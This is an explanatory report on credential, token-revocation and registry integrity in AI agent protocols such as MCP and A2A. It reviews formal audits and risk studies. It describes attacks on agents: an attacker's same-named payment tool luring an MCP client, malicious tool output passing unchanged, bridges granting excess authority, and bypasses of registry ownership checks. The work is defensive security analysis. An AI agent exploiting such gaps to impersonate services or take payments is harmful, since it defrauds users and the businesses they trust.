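# Credential and registry integrity in AI agent communication protocols

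## The protocols, their registries and their credentials

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions, often by calling tools or other agents. Since 2024, several companies and open-source groups have published protocols, or shared rules for messages, so that agents from different makers can find and work with each other. The security of these protocols depends partly on credential and registry integrity, which means that agents' directory entries are true and that the keys and passes agents show each other are genuine, limited to the access needed, and still in force. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, audited five such protocols and found gaps in this integrity in all of them.

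Suppose a traveller asks a software travel agent to book a flight to Lisbon. The travel agent doesn't sell tickets, so it searches a *registry*, a directory that lists agents or tool servers so that others can find them. One *registry entry* gives a name, a description and an address for a booking agent at fares.example. The travel agent must decide whether the software at that address belongs to the ticket seller whose name it uses. This makes the travel agent a *verifier*, the party that accepts or refuses a registry entry, a signature or a credential. A thief's program that passes itself off as the booking agent would be committing *impersonation*.

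Suppose the entry is sound. The traveller has an account at fares.example with a saved bank card, and the travel agent needs permission to use it. A *credential* is data that proves an identity or a permission, such as a key, a certificate or a token. The seller's authorization server asks the traveller to approve, then issues an *access token*, a usually short-lived credential that the travel agent sends with each request. The booking agent is now the verifier, because it has to decide whether to accept the token. It takes the job and may pass the payment to a third agent, along with some of the authority. This forms a *delegation chain*.

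The following week the traveller stops using the travel program and withdraws her permission. Withdrawing a credential before it expires is *revocation*, and it may not take effect everywhere at once. The *exposure window* runs from the decision to revoke until the last verifier rejects the credential. During this window, the discarded program can still buy tickets with her card. Issue, use, renewal, expiry and revocation make up the *credential lifecycle*.

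### Five protocols, two of them called ACP

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to connect an agent to tools and data. The host, the application in which the model works, runs one or more clients, and each client communicates with an MCP server that offers a service such as flight search or a calendar. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *The 2026-07-28 Specification*, report close to half a billion downloads a month of the main MCP software kits. In the current version, which they describe, a client no longer opens a session with the server. Instead, each request is self-contained and includes the client's name. In their sample request that name is "my-app", which any program could write, so a server needs other proof of who is calling.

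To find a server, a client needs either a registry or a developer who types in the address. Model Context Protocol (2025) opened an official MCP Registry as a preview in September 2025. It is still in preview, and Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* warns that data resets may occur before general release. Server names are based on a domain or GitHub account, written in reverse order as in com.example/server, and the registry ties each name to a verified account or domain. Model Context Protocol asks host applications to use downstream registries, such as marketplaces, instead of reading this one directly, so the travel agent would normally get a server's entry second-hand. Two newer features help clients find servers less than their names suggest. The optional `server/discover` call asks a server what it can do, but the client must already have the address. "Server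 cards", which would let a client learn about a server without connecting, were still in a working group in August 2026, according to *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026).

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects one agent to another, whereas MCP connects an agent to its tools. The travel agent would use A2A to hand over the whole booking, follow its progress and collect the ticket. Each agent publishes an *agent card*, a document with its name, skills, address and login requirements. A client that knows the agent's domain can fetch the card from a standard address there. Otherwise, it needs a catalogue run by someone else. The Linux Foundation describes A2A as the protocol for work between companies and MCP as the one for internal tools. In practice the distinction is less clear, since an MCP server can run on another company's computers.

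The Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation's body for agent software, now hosts both MCP and A2A. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, later donated it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that A2A moved in August 2026 to the Agentic AI Foundation, which already hosted MCP. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes A2A as a "Growth Stage" project there, with more than 150 organisations behind it. The foundation was formed in December 2025 and, by its own count, had 305 members by 22 October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Each project makes its own technical decisions. MCP's core maintainers draw up its roadmap with its working groups, and A2A has a technical steering committee with seats for companies such as Google,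 Microsoft and AWS.

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) gives each agent a *DID*, a decentralized identifier, which resolves to a document holding its owner's public keys. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes three layers: one for identity and encrypted communication, one in which two agents agree on how they will talk, and one for the application's messages. Agents find each other through DIDs and machine-readable descriptions published on the open web. ANP's own team maintains it in a public code repository, and it does not appear in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Projects* list. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) wrongly expands the initials as "Agent Negotiation Protocol" and rates its specification the least mature of the five. Three months later, the same two researchers and three co-authors published a better account, which uses the correct name and credits ANP with the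 strongest built-in security mechanisms in their study.

Two protocols share the abbreviation ACP. One, the *Agent Communication Protocol*, did much the same job as A2A. IBM Research launched it in March 2025 for its BeeAI platform and gave it to the Linux Foundation later that month. A client found agents by asking a server it already knew for the list at `/agents`. In the project's tutorial, the server returns a name ("echo"), a description ("Echoes everything") and an empty field for further information, and the client has to trust the server for all of it.

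This protocol no longer exists separately. Blair and Segal (2025), writing for IBM and Google, announced in *ACP Joins Forces with A2A* on 29 August 2025 that it was merging into A2A and that its team would wind down development. The code repository, BeeAI's *Agent Communication Protocol (ACP)*, had become read-only two days earlier. *What is Agent Communication Protocol (ACP)?*, by Besen and Gutowska, now directs IBM's readers to migration instructions. Zheng and colleagues are therefore right to call the protocol archived, although their bibliography still lists it as "under active development". Zheng and Zhang had also presented it as an evolving standard. Findings about the protocol still matter to anyone who runs an old server, but anyone who wants to change the rules has to take the change to A2A.

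The *Agent Client Protocol* is still active and connects a code editor to a coding agent, which can then read and write the developer's files. Zheng and Zhang name JetBrains' editors, Zed, Claude Code and Codex CLI among the software that uses it. The programmer who wrote the traveller's travel agent may use it too, but the traveller never does. Finding an agent is mostly a matter of setup, since the developer chooses which one the editor will run. Like ANP, the protocol is not on the foundation's list, and its contributors work in their own public repository.

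Full protocol names are safer than the abbreviation "ACP", which causes confusion in practice. Zou and colleagues needed a footnote to explain which ACP an earlier survey meant, and the founding announcement of the Agentic AI Foundation credits OpenAI with contributing an "ACP" without spelling out the initials.

### Signatures, certificates, DIDs and tokens

A digital signature needs a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. Two operations do the work:

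- Sign(private key, message) → signature
- Verify(public key, message, signature) → yes or no

If the ticket seller signs its agent card and somebody changes one character of the address, Verify returns no. A yes shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this text. It does not show who signed it or whether the text is still current, because last year's signed card also passes.

A *certificate* is a signed statement that pairs a name with its holder's public key until a given date. A certificate authority, a company or other body that verifiers already trust, signs it after checking that the applicant controls the name, so verifiers don't have to check this themselves. On the web, the name is a domain such as fares.example.

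With a DID, the verifier instead looks up the identifier, obtains the document behind it and reads the public key there. The owner can therefore change keys without changing the identifier. How much the key proves depends on where the document comes from. With the common web-based DIDs, the verifier downloads it from the owner's domain, so an attacker who takes over the domain can put in new keys.

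Access tokens come from OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to use your account" screens on the web. OAuth separates three roles, which Model Context Protocol (2025) maps onto its own parts. The MCP client requests access on behalf of the user, the authorization server interacts with the user and issues the token, and the MCP server accepts the token and answers the request. Usually, the travel agent sends the traveller to a web page of the authorization server, she approves, the page returns a one-time code, and the travel agent exchanges the code for a token. The token has an expiry time and a *scope*, the list of things it permits. An ordinary token works for whoever presents it, so a thief can use a stolen copy until the server refuses it.

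Real deployments have more parties than this. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* describes a single user with several clients, servers and authorization servers, and databases and outside services behind them. Soria Parra and Delimarsky acknowledge that MCP authorization also assumes a person in a browser, but more and more callers are agents that run in the cloud for an absent user or hand narrower authority to sub-agents. A standard way to recognise such agents is on MCP's roadmap. Zou and colleagues make the same criticism of OAuth in general, which has a human authorise an application, whereas two agents have to authenticate each other.

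### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

Protocol specifications use three capitalised words, defined in a 1997 internet standard, to show how binding a rule is. Software has to follow a MUST rule to conform. SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for a good reason, and MAY marks an option. The authorization rules in Model Context Protocol (2026), published in July, use all three. MCP servers MUST implement Protected Resource Metadata, a document that points a client to the right authorization server. Clients and authorization servers SHOULD support Client ID Metadata Documents, which let a client identify itself by the web address of its description. They MAY also support Dynamic Client Registration, an older method, deprecated by MCP's maintainers, in which a client registers itself with each authorization server.

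A specification's wording determines what a critic can fairly claim. Zheng and colleagues report a protocol violation only where software breaks a MUST. They call a departure from a SHOULD a gap against a recommendation, and they call a problem a design gap where the specification has no rule. A traveller whose card keeps being charged for other people's flights is harmed in any of these cases, but the distinction determines whether the remedy is to repair a product or rewrite the standard.

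### Four questions that are easy to confuse

A ticket seller can show that it controls fares.example by placing a file or record there that only the domain's owner could place. This check is useful, but it shows only that the seller controls the name. A fraudster can register fares-lisbon.example and prove control of it in the same way.

To check that the other side holds the private key, the travel agent sends it a fresh random number to sign. Only a holder of the key can produce the signature, and an eavesdropper can't reuse an earlier one because the number is new each time. However, a thief who has copied the key also passes the check.

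Cryptography cannot establish whether an agent is able and honest. An agent card is the owner's description of its own product, and a signature on it proves only who wrote it. A2A makes ability and honesty harder to judge by design, since agents need not reveal their plans, tools or prompts to each other. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, observe of MCP that "capability exposure is easy to standardize, but trust is not". Evidence has to come from tests, a track record or somebody else's endorsement. The worst misreading in this field is probably to take "verified" beside a registry name as evidence that the agent is able and honest, when the registry checked only who controls the name.

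An agent's permission to act can change while everything else about it stays the same. After the traveller withdraws her permission, the booking agent should refuse the travel agent, even though the travel agent's name, key and trustworthiness haven't changed.

TLS, the encryption behind https addresses, prevents outsiders from reading messages in transit or altering them unnoticed. The auditors take this protection for granted. A TLS certificate also indicates that a certificate authority verified the applicant's control of the domain when the certificate was issued. It doesn't verify the name in the registry or identify which of several agents at fares.example has answered. The connection shows that the server holds the private key matching the certificate, but TLS authenticates the client only if both sides use mutual TLS, in which the client presents a certificate too. This authentication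 covers only the two ends of the connection, so if a marketplace passes on the booking agent's card, TLS authenticates the marketplace and not the booking agent. TLS also doesn't check whether an agent is honest or still has permission to act, so an encrypted connection can carry a revoked token.

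## What five protocols require, and what testing found

To find out whether a protocol requires servers to refuse revoked tokens, a reader has to go through its credential rules slowly, noting for each rule who must act, when, what they must do and how binding the wording is. Zheng and Zhang quote one such rule from MCP's authorization rules: "Servers SHOULD enforce token expiration and rotation". Under this rule, the server should stop accepting a token after some time and have it replaced. Because the word is SHOULD, a server can accept the same token for a year and still conform if its maker has a good reason.

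The sentence also sets no maximum age for a token. If a traveller withdraws her permission on Tuesday and her token expires on Friday, the sentence doesn't require the token to be revoked early. Unless another sentence does, the specification has a gap, which is harder to spot than weak wording because there is no text to examine. Zheng and Zhang therefore checked each protocol against a fixed list of eleven security principles. The finding that all five protocols fall short comes from one of these principles, "Credential & Registry Integrity".

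### From a sentence to a test

Zheng and Zhang set out their method in March 2026, and Zheng and colleagues applied a larger version, called AgentThread, in June. The researchers collect a protocol's prose, schemas, examples and code by hand. Where these conflict, normative prose takes precedence over the schema, and the schema over sample code. Software then proposes a record for each clause, with its actor, its strength and a link to the passage, and rejects the record if the passage is not in the document. This produced 37 clauses for MCP, 17 for A2A, 16 for ANP and 15 for the Agent Client Protocol. For the Agent Communication Protocol, the June paper gives 8 in one place and 12 in another.

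Each check gets a label that shows how much support it has in the specification.

| Label | What the specification contains | What a failed check means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandated | A MUST | The software does not conform | MCP servers must sanitize tool output |
| Recommended | A SHOULD or best-practice advice | A gap against a recommendation | MCP token expiry |
| Hardening | No rule; the researchers supply one | A gap in the design | Limits on passing A2A authority onward |
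| Completeness | A whole layer missing or vague | A gap in the structure | ANP's session rules, as judged in March |

In this kind of audit, researchers can write a demanding list of requirements and then report that every protocol fails it. The labels let a reader who distrusts the list ignore the last two rows and keep only the failures that the protocol's own text supports.

From the clauses, the software builds a model in TLA+, a language that describes a system by its possible states. Every such model has the same form:

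Init ∧ □[Next]_vars

*Init* is the starting state and *Next* lists the permitted steps. The box means "always", so each step must be one of those listed or leave the variables unchanged. An *invariant* is a statement that should be true in every state the system can reach. The program TLC searches those states, and if it finds one where the invariant is false, it prints the steps that led there. TLC stops at the first failure, so the researchers run it separately for each invariant.

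They also sort the steps into three kinds: those the protocol permits, those the environment causes (such as a token expiring), and those an attacker takes. A reader of the trace can then see whether the failure requires an attacker. Where a clause has two plausible readings, the model includes both.

A trace through a model does not show how real software behaves, so the researchers wrote an adapter for each protocol. The adapter turns the steps of the trace into calls to the SDK, the software kit developers build with, and checks the invariant again after every call. When the SDK had no function for the missing control, the researchers recorded its absence from the source code and kept this evidence separate from observed behaviour. To account for false alarms, they used one verdict for traces caused by a mistake in the model and another for traces caused by ambiguous text. In the March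 study, ANP had the largest share of ambiguous results.

### The session closes and the credential stays valid

Zheng and Zhang write the credential principle as a formula:

session_state[s] = "CLOSED" ⇒ credentials[s] = "REVOKED"

The requirement is that if session *s* has closed, its credential has been withdrawn. This fails only when the session has closed but its credential has not been withdrawn. In MCP, two ordinary steps lead to that case.

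| Step | Session | Credential | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | None | True |
| The client opens a session | Open | Valid | True |
| The client closes it | CLOSED | Still valid | False |

In this trace, which involves no attack, the travel agent connects to a flight-search server, finishes its work and disconnects, but anyone with a copy of the credential can still use it. Zheng and colleagues label this a recommendation gap because the specification does not define revocation and only recommends limits on token lifetimes. The MCP SDK failed in the same way when they tested it.

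The MCP specification has a mandatory requirement (a MUST) for handling tool output, yet five malicious test inputs passed through the SDK unchanged. A developer can report this as a bug and expect a fix, whereas for the credential trace, the developer can only propose a new rule.

### The credential row for all five protocols

Zheng and colleagues report their results in a matrix of eleven checks across five protocols and in a summary of the tests on each SDK. The matrix and the summary are not fully consistent on the credential and registry check.

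| Protocol | Matrix | Test summary | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Specification and software fail | Same | Recommended |
| A2A | Specification and software fail | Same | Hardening |
| ANP | Specification fails | Mechanism exists, enforcement incomplete | None stated |
| Agent Communication Protocol | Specification and software fail | Same | None stated |
| Agent Client Protocol | Specification fails | Specification and software fail | Hardening |

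ANP's two entries are roughly compatible if "incomplete" means that the SDK does part of the job. The two entries for the Agent Client Protocol contradict each other, because a test either reproduced the credential failure in its software or did not. The test summary also lists a failed capability check for the same protocol where the matrix has "not applicable". The paper's headline count of 12 findings confirmed in software matches the matrix, but the test summary lists 20 confirmed failures. Until the matrix or the test summary is corrected, it is safer to treat the Agent Client Protocol's credential gap as a finding about the protocol's text rather than its software.

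None of the three labelled results violates a mandatory (MUST) requirement. "All five protocols fail" therefore means that none has a binding rule of the kind the researchers looked for, not that five development teams ignored their own standards.

Zheng and colleagues' matrix has 55 cells, of which 35 are specification-level findings, 10 are passes and 10 are checks that do not apply. They write that two gaps appear in all five protocols, one in credentials and registries and the other in audit records. But in their matrix, no protocol passes the checks on user consent or on safe behaviour after an error either, so credentials and registries are one of four weaknesses that all five share.

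The paper uses the number 35 for three different counts: specification findings, TLC checks on the single-protocol models, and records of who is responsible for which control. Only 24 of the checks failed, so at least 11 of the findings have no corresponding failure among them. Three of these concern protocols in combination, for which the researchers built separate models, and the other eight presumably rest on reading the text.

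The 80 tests are just as varied. Sixty-four ran against the five protocols' SDKs: 18 for MCP, 16 for the Agent Client Protocol, 13 for A2A, 9 for the Agent Communication Protocol and 8 for ANP. Nine tested protocols in combination. The last seven sent malicious content through three of MCP's official sample servers, which is a serious problem but unrelated to token revocation.

### Small models and old versions

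The models are small. In March, Zheng and Zhang used two or three agents and two capabilities. The June model of MCP has three sessions, three tools and eight messages, and TLC explored at most 12 operations in any model. These limits don't weaken the credential finding, since a bad state that appears after two steps in a small system also exists in a large one. But the ten passes show only that no failure appeared within those limits. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against reading their counts as estimates of how common these problems are in use.

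The choice of documents, which people make by hand, can reverse a verdict. In March, Zheng and Zhang judged ANP by a white paper. In June, Zheng and colleagues used ANP's public repository instead and found binding rules on encryption and identity. This time ANP passed the checks on message format, session lifecycle and identity. ANP seems unlikely to have changed that much in three months.

The March paper also doesn't make clear which MCP documents it used. Its bibliography cites the launch specification of November 2024, which had no authorization framework, according to *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026), a history of the protocol's five revisions. The recommendation on token expiry must therefore come from a later text. The June paper is clearer. It cites the November 2025 revision, retrieved in March 2026, and names the SDK versions tested, such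 as 1.26.0 for MCP and 0.3.25 for A2A.

### What the formula leaves out

The principle has "registry" in its name, but its formula includes only sessions and credentials. Neither paper gives an invariant about who owns a registry entry, whether its address is current, or how a registry removes false entries. The nearest thing is a separate principle, *capability attestation*, which requires an agent's description of its tools to carry cryptographic proof of who wrote it. MCP fails that check in both text and software, and the Agent Communication Protocol fails it in its text. A2A passes, which is odd because Zheng and Zhang wrote in March that signing an agent card is optional and that no protocol binds such descriptions cryptographically. The check does not apply to ANP or the Agent Client Protocol. So there is reasonable formal evidence for a credential gap in all five protocols, but very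 little for a registry gap.

Even for credentials, the end of a session is a doubtful trigger. Suppose the traveller closes her travel program at night but wants it to keep watching the price of the Lisbon flight. Her OAuth permission is meant to outlast the session. If the seller enforced the formula, she would have to approve the program again every morning, and people stop reading an approval screen they see every day.

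The opposite case, in which she withdraws her permission while the program is still running, is worse. The session is open, so the left side of the formula is false and the formula is true whatever happens to the token. A protocol could satisfy this invariant in every state and still let the program charge her card after she has told it to stop.

The formula is also too strict about timing. As an invariant, it must hold in every state, so a system that revokes the credential one step after closing the session fails just as a system that never revokes it does. The model also gives each credential a single status, but in practice several servers may accept the same token and learn of its revocation at different times. The formula therefore cannot represent a six-hour exposure window in which some servers still accept a revoked token.

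Testing an MCP SDK, which developers use to build clients and servers, also doesn't show whether a token stays valid after a session closes. An SDK that sends no revocation request at that point lacks a useful feature, but the authorization server controls how long the token lasts, and a company may have configured that server to issue tokens that expire after five minutes.

A better invariant would follow the permission:

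permission[p] = "WITHDRAWN" ⇒ credentials[p] = "REVOKED"

This version would still need a time limit and a separate status for each verifier before it could serve as a requirement. MCP would probably fail it too, because Zheng and colleagues found no rule on revocation in the MCP specification, and that absence does not depend on how they formalized the requirement. Their conclusion therefore holds, though their trace is a weak illustration of the harm.

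### MCP no longer has a session to close

While the June paper was in preparation, MCP's maintainers were removing the sessions that the formula refers to. They fixed the release candidate on 21 May, and its announcement describes the change (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Under the November 2025 revision, a client that called a tool over the web first sent an `initialize` request, and the server could reply with a session ID for the client to repeat in every later message. Sessions were already optional for servers, as the Agentic AI Foundation points out, so the formula never applied to every MCP server. The July 2026 revision drops both the `initialize` exchange and the session ID, and Model Context Protocol lists these first among the major changes. The final text went live on 28 July, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

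If no session ever closes, the left side of the implication is never true, so the formula is always true. The new version of MCP would therefore pass the check that MCP failed in June, but this would not be an improvement, because a stolen token is as useful to a thief as before.

The release candidate tightened authorization in six places. For example, clients must check which authorization server answered them, and must register again when a service moves to a different one. None of the six changes requires anyone to revoke a token. One explains how a client asks certain authorization servers for a *refresh token*, a credential that lets it get new access tokens without going back to the user. This is convenient for the overnight price watch, but it gives the traveller one more credential to withdraw.

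In the Model Context Protocol, servers that need to remember something between requests now return an explicit *handle*. In the protocol's shopping basket example, the server returns a `basket_id`, which the model includes in later calls. The announcement lists as an advantage that the model can see handles, combine them and pass them between steps. But if a server lets anyone who knows the `basket_id` change the basket, the handle has become a credential with no stated expiry and no method of revocation. A careful server would check the caller's token on each call and use the handle only to find the basket.

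The June result still applies to servers running the 2025 revision, and there may be many of them. Dhamsania warns that servers from MCP's first year are probably built on assumptions that later revisions dropped.

### Rules with an owner and no mechanism

Zheng and colleagues examined four protocols, leaving out the archived Agent Communication Protocol. For each control, they recorded whom the specification makes responsible and whether the SDK provides any mechanism for it. They found 32 gaps. In 18 of these, the specification names a responsible party but the SDK provides no mechanism. The other 14 include duties that the specification splits between several parties and duties that it assigns to nobody.

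ANP's check of an agent's DID was the only security control in the four protocols that had both an owner and working enforcement. The other controls that worked were structural, such as rejecting a badly formed message.

These 18 gaps may be the paper's most useful finding for anyone who runs such software, because they are places where a reader of the specification can wrongly assume a control is in place. For example, a company reads that servers should expire tokens, installs the official SDK and assumes it handles expiry. But the count doesn't show that 18 controls are missing from real deployments. A company can enforce expiry in its authorization server or in a gateway in front of its tools, and a study of SDKs would not detect either.

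Nobody is responsible for the duties that arise where two protocols meet. The researchers modelled eight pairings, including MCP with A2A and one MCP server that relays calls to another. Each pairing needs a *bridge*, the software that carries content or authority from one side to the other. TLC found violations of 30 of the 43 security requirements on these pairings. MCP with A2A had the most, with seven of its nine requirements violated. In that pairing, text from a tool could enter the bridge and give an agent on the A2A side more authority than anyone had granted it, and neither protocol's logs would contain a full record of what happened.

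The relay between MCP servers is the pairing that matters most for credentials. The traveller's program trusts the server it talks to but cannot check the server behind it. In the March study, this arrangement failed all five requirements, including one against forwarding credentials from one server to the next. When ANP is joined to MCP or A2A, it still establishes who an agent is, but this does not limit what the agent sends or how much authority it passes on.

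The models' 30 failures out of 43 show what the written rules permit, not how often real products fail. Neither protocol's specification defines the bridge, so the researchers had to decide what it could do. Only two of the eight pairings were tested outside the model, in nine tests altogether. The March study had reported 20 failures out of 21 requirements. The June rate is lower, probably in part because of 12 added checks on whether a bridge stays within its own permissions.

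### A risk matrix and a wrong payment provider

Four months before the AgentThread paper, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, covered some of the registry ground that the formula misses. Their protocols were MCP, A2A, ANP and Agora, in which agents negotiate their own message formats. They list twelve weaknesses, four each for the time when somebody sets up an agent, runs it and updates it. Each weakness gets a likelihood *L* and an impact *I* from 1 to 3, and the risk is

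R = L × I

A product of 1 or 2 counts as low risk, 3 or 4 as medium, and 6 or 9 as high. The scores come from expert judgement of the protocols' designs, since there were few public deployments and little incident data. Each score depended mainly on whether a protocol requires a safeguard, makes it optional or omits it.

Their reasoning about revocation agrees with the formal work. MCP does not require anyone to revoke tokens after an update. A2A inherits OAuth's support for replacing tokens but does not require an agent to log in again when its abilities change. ANP protects an agent's identity well, but credentials issued by an application can stay valid after an update.

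Anbiaee and colleagues' registry ratings are less convincing. They rate MCP badly on names because anyone can publish a server and nothing enforces unique names. This overlooks the name checks in MCP's official registry, which was already open, though the criticism still holds for the many servers that clients find elsewhere. They rate ANP well on names because each DID is unique, but a fraudster can still register a different DID that looks respectable. They themselves warn elsewhere in the paper that malicious ANP agents can imitate reputable ones.

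The researchers also ran an experiment on MCP. A client connected to two servers, one run by a bank-approved payment provider and the other by an attacker. Both servers offered a payment tool with the same name, and the client had to authorize a payment through the approved provider. The researchers varied the rule the client used to choose between the tools and ran each of seven set-ups 100 times.

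When the client took the first match, it chose the attacker in all 100 trials where the attacker was listed first and in none of the 100 where the honest server was. The order of filenames in a registry folder had the same effect. When the client picked the tool whose description best fitted the task, it always chose the server with the more reassuring description. When the attacker copied the honest description word for word and the client broke the tie at random, the payment went to the attacker 52 times.

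These percentages don't measure how often commercial clients make this mistake, because the researchers wrote the client's selection rules themselves. A fixed rule applied to a fixed list gives the same result in every trial, and 52 out of 100 is consistent with a coin toss, which has an expected result of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The experiment does show that MCP lets a client treat a tool's name as its identity, and that an attacker can exploit this without breaking any encryption. Anbiaee and colleagues propose binding each tool to its provider with a signature or certificate. That would let the client identify the server it is about to pay, although a language model could still choose the attacker's tool because of its description.

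### Fourteen weaknesses, two protocols tested

An earlier comparison has a more impressive summary and a shakier basis. Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025), in *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, assessed A2A, the Agent Communication Protocol and CORAL, a protocol that combines agent messages with payments on a blockchain. They used a list of 14 weaknesses and calculated an exposure score for each protocol:

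Exposure = confirmed weaknesses + 0.5 × partial weaknesses

A2A came out worst with 12, followed by the Agent Communication Protocol with 9 and CORAL with 7.

The three scores rest on different kinds of evidence. For CORAL, the researchers attacked the official server in 50 trials. For the Agent Communication Protocol, they built a simulation that enforced only some of the signature checks, to imitate careless deployments. Forged and replayed messages got through, which shows the danger of making signatures optional but doesn't measure how many operators leave them off. The researchers did not test A2A. Its 12 "confirmed" weaknesses come from published literature, some of it by the same three researchers.

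CORAL's score does not follow from the paper's own results either. The detailed table lists four weaknesses as confirmed, seven as theoretical and none as partial. The formula gives theoretical weaknesses no weight, so the score should be 4.

The individual tests on CORAL are much better evidence than the totals. In all 50 trials, the server accepted a connection from an attacker who knew a session's ID but used the wrong secret key. It also accepted an invented agent name 50 times out of 50. Both failures allow impersonation, even though CORAL's design includes DIDs and signed transactions. The same server rejected every forged or replayed message and never leaked data between sessions. Louck and colleagues conclude that CORAL has a sound architecture and a faulty implementation, which seems fair for the parts they tested.

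Three of the 14 weaknesses directly concern credentials and registries: tokens without a time limit, privileges that still work after being withdrawn, and false entries in discovery. The researchers class A2A as vulnerable to all three and the Agent Communication Protocol as partly protected against each. They credit CORAL with solving the second problem because its blockchain records every permission change. They base this on CORAL's design and report no results from trying to use a permission after it was withdrawn.

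A2A's position varies across these studies, which is why they shouldn't be used to rank protocols. Louck and colleagues rate it the worst of three protocols. Anbiaee and colleagues, comparing how agents are set up, place it below ANP and above MCP and Agora. In the AgentThread matrix, it has 6 findings against MCP's 10 and passes the identity check. The studies use different lists of weaknesses, compare different protocols, and apply different standards of proof.

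On credentials, the three studies do agree that A2A's rules require neither short-lived tokens nor token revocation. Their agreement is some evidence, but weaker than three independent findings would be, because all three groups worked from the same public documents or commentary on them, and the later papers cite earlier ones. Only Zheng and colleagues checked the claim against A2A's software, and they checked a single version of its SDK.

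## Registering an agent: proving control of a name

The formal studies contain almost nothing about who may add a name to a registry, so the requirements have to come from the frauds that registration should prevent. Suppose the ticket seller at fares.example wants to list its booking agent. The registry should establish four things before it publishes the entry.

To register an agent, the seller first proves control of the name by placing a record at fares.example. Without this check, a fraudster could take the seller's exact name by applying first.

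If the entry will contain a public key, the seller must also sign something with the matching private key. Otherwise, a fraudster could copy the seller's public key into its own entry. Every receipt the real booking agent signed would then verify against the fraudster's entry, and the fraudster could claim the seller's sales record as its own.

An applicant's right to use a brand or company name is harder to establish, because the evidence has to come from outside the network, from a company register, a trade mark or a call to the seller's head office. Checking that evidence stops an applicant who controls some other domain from listing itself as the seller's official agent.

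Finally, the registry compares the proposed name with those it already lists. A name that differs by one letter can mislead a hurried developer or a language model, even if the applicant claims no connection with the seller. The comparison also catches confusing names chosen by accident.

Software can check in seconds whether a registrant controls a name and holds a key, with a yes-or-no result. Questions about brands and similar names require judgement, someone to pay for it, and a way to appeal. The official MCP Registry, which lists tool servers, does the checks that software can do.

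### What the official MCP Registry checks

Model Context Protocol requires publishers to log in, and the login method determines which names they may use. Someone who logs in with the GitHub account "alice" may publish names that begin io.github.alice/. To publish under a GitHub organisation's name, a user must now be an Owner of that organisation. Ordinary membership used to be enough, so any member of a company's GitHub organisation could have published or overwritten servers under the company's name. The usual interactive login can't read organisation membership from GitHub, so under the stricter rule even an Owner has to publish through an automated GitHub job or with a personal access token.

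A domain owner proves control with a key pair:

1. The publisher generates the keys and puts the public one into the domain's DNS settings, in a text record of the form `v=MCPv1; k=<algorithm>; p=<public key>`.
2. The publishing tool signs a timestamp with the private key.
3. The registry looks up the record at the domain and runs Verify(p, timestamp, signature).

If the check succeeds, the seller may publish names that begin with example.fares/, its domain in reverse. Signing the time presumably prevents reuse of an old signature, as signing a fresh random number would. With the web-file method, the seller puts the same record in a file at a fixed path on its site, `/.well-known/mcp-registry-auth`. The registry fetches the file without following redirects and refuses private network addresses.

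The DNS method shows that the publisher can edit the domain's settings, while the web file shows only that the publisher can place a file on the website, which a web designer or hosting company may also be able to do. A thief who has broken into the seller's DNS account can also pass the DNS check, so Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* goes too far in promising that "only the legitimate owner" of an account or domain can publish under its name.

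Old keys are a further weakness. The registry tries every valid key it finds in the domain's DNS records, and Model Context Protocol asks publishers to remove retired ones. The records have no expiry date, so if the seller changes its key after an employee leaves but forgets to delete the old record, the former employee can probably still publish in the seller's name with the old private key.

Logging in proves a right to the name but not to the software behind it. Many entries point to a package in a public library such as npm, for JavaScript, or PyPI, for Python. The registry requires the package to contain the server's registered name, which goes in a field called `mcpName` in npm and in a line of the package's description in PyPI, where the publisher may hide it in a comment. Only someone who can publish the package can add this name, so a fraudster can't list the seller's genuine package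 as io.github.mallory/booking, gain satisfied users and later point the entry to something else.

The registry accepts only the official public libraries and refuses mirrors, according to its requirements as reposted by Glama (2026). If publishers could name any library, the marker would prove little, because a fraudster could run a private copy of npm and put a package there under the seller's package name with any marker it wanted.

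Single-file bundles in the MCPB format have no ownership marker. The publisher supplies the bundle's web address, which must contain the letters "mcp", and a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. Model Context Protocol leaves it to clients to compare the hash with the file before they install it. A match shows that the client has the file the entry describes, but not that the publisher made it, so the rules seem to let anyone list another developer's bundle under a name of their own.

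A remote server, which runs on its owner's computers, has no package to mark. According to Lebedel's guide for publishers, *The MCP Registry*, a server with a domain-based name must have its address on that domain or a subdomain. An entry under example.fares/ can therefore point to booking.fares.example but not to an address on a fraudster's domain. Lebedel mentions this rule only for domain-based names. The registry doesn't connect to the address to check whether anything answers.

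The registry entry holds a name, a location, instructions for running the software and descriptive text, but no key that a client could use to recognise the server later. The key in the DNS record identifies the publisher to the registry, and the travel agent never uses it.

### Two checks that failed

Two security advisories from May 2026 describe ways around these checks. NVD's *CVE-2026-45781 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, concerns container images, which are programs packaged with everything they need to run. To check the ownership marker, the registry fetched information from the library that hosts the image. If the library returned a "too many requests" error, the registry skipped the check and accepted the entry. Any logged-in publisher could then attach its own name to an image it didn't control. For other package types, a failed fetch stopped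 publication. The maintainers fixed the fault in version 1.7.9 of the registry software.

The rule about markers was sound and written down, but the software treated a check it could not complete as passed. Instead of waiting for a busy moment, an attacker could perhaps have used up the registry's allowance of requests by flooding it with submissions. Nobody could have discovered this from the publishing rules alone, because a tester would have had to make the library reject the registry's requests and watch what the registry did.

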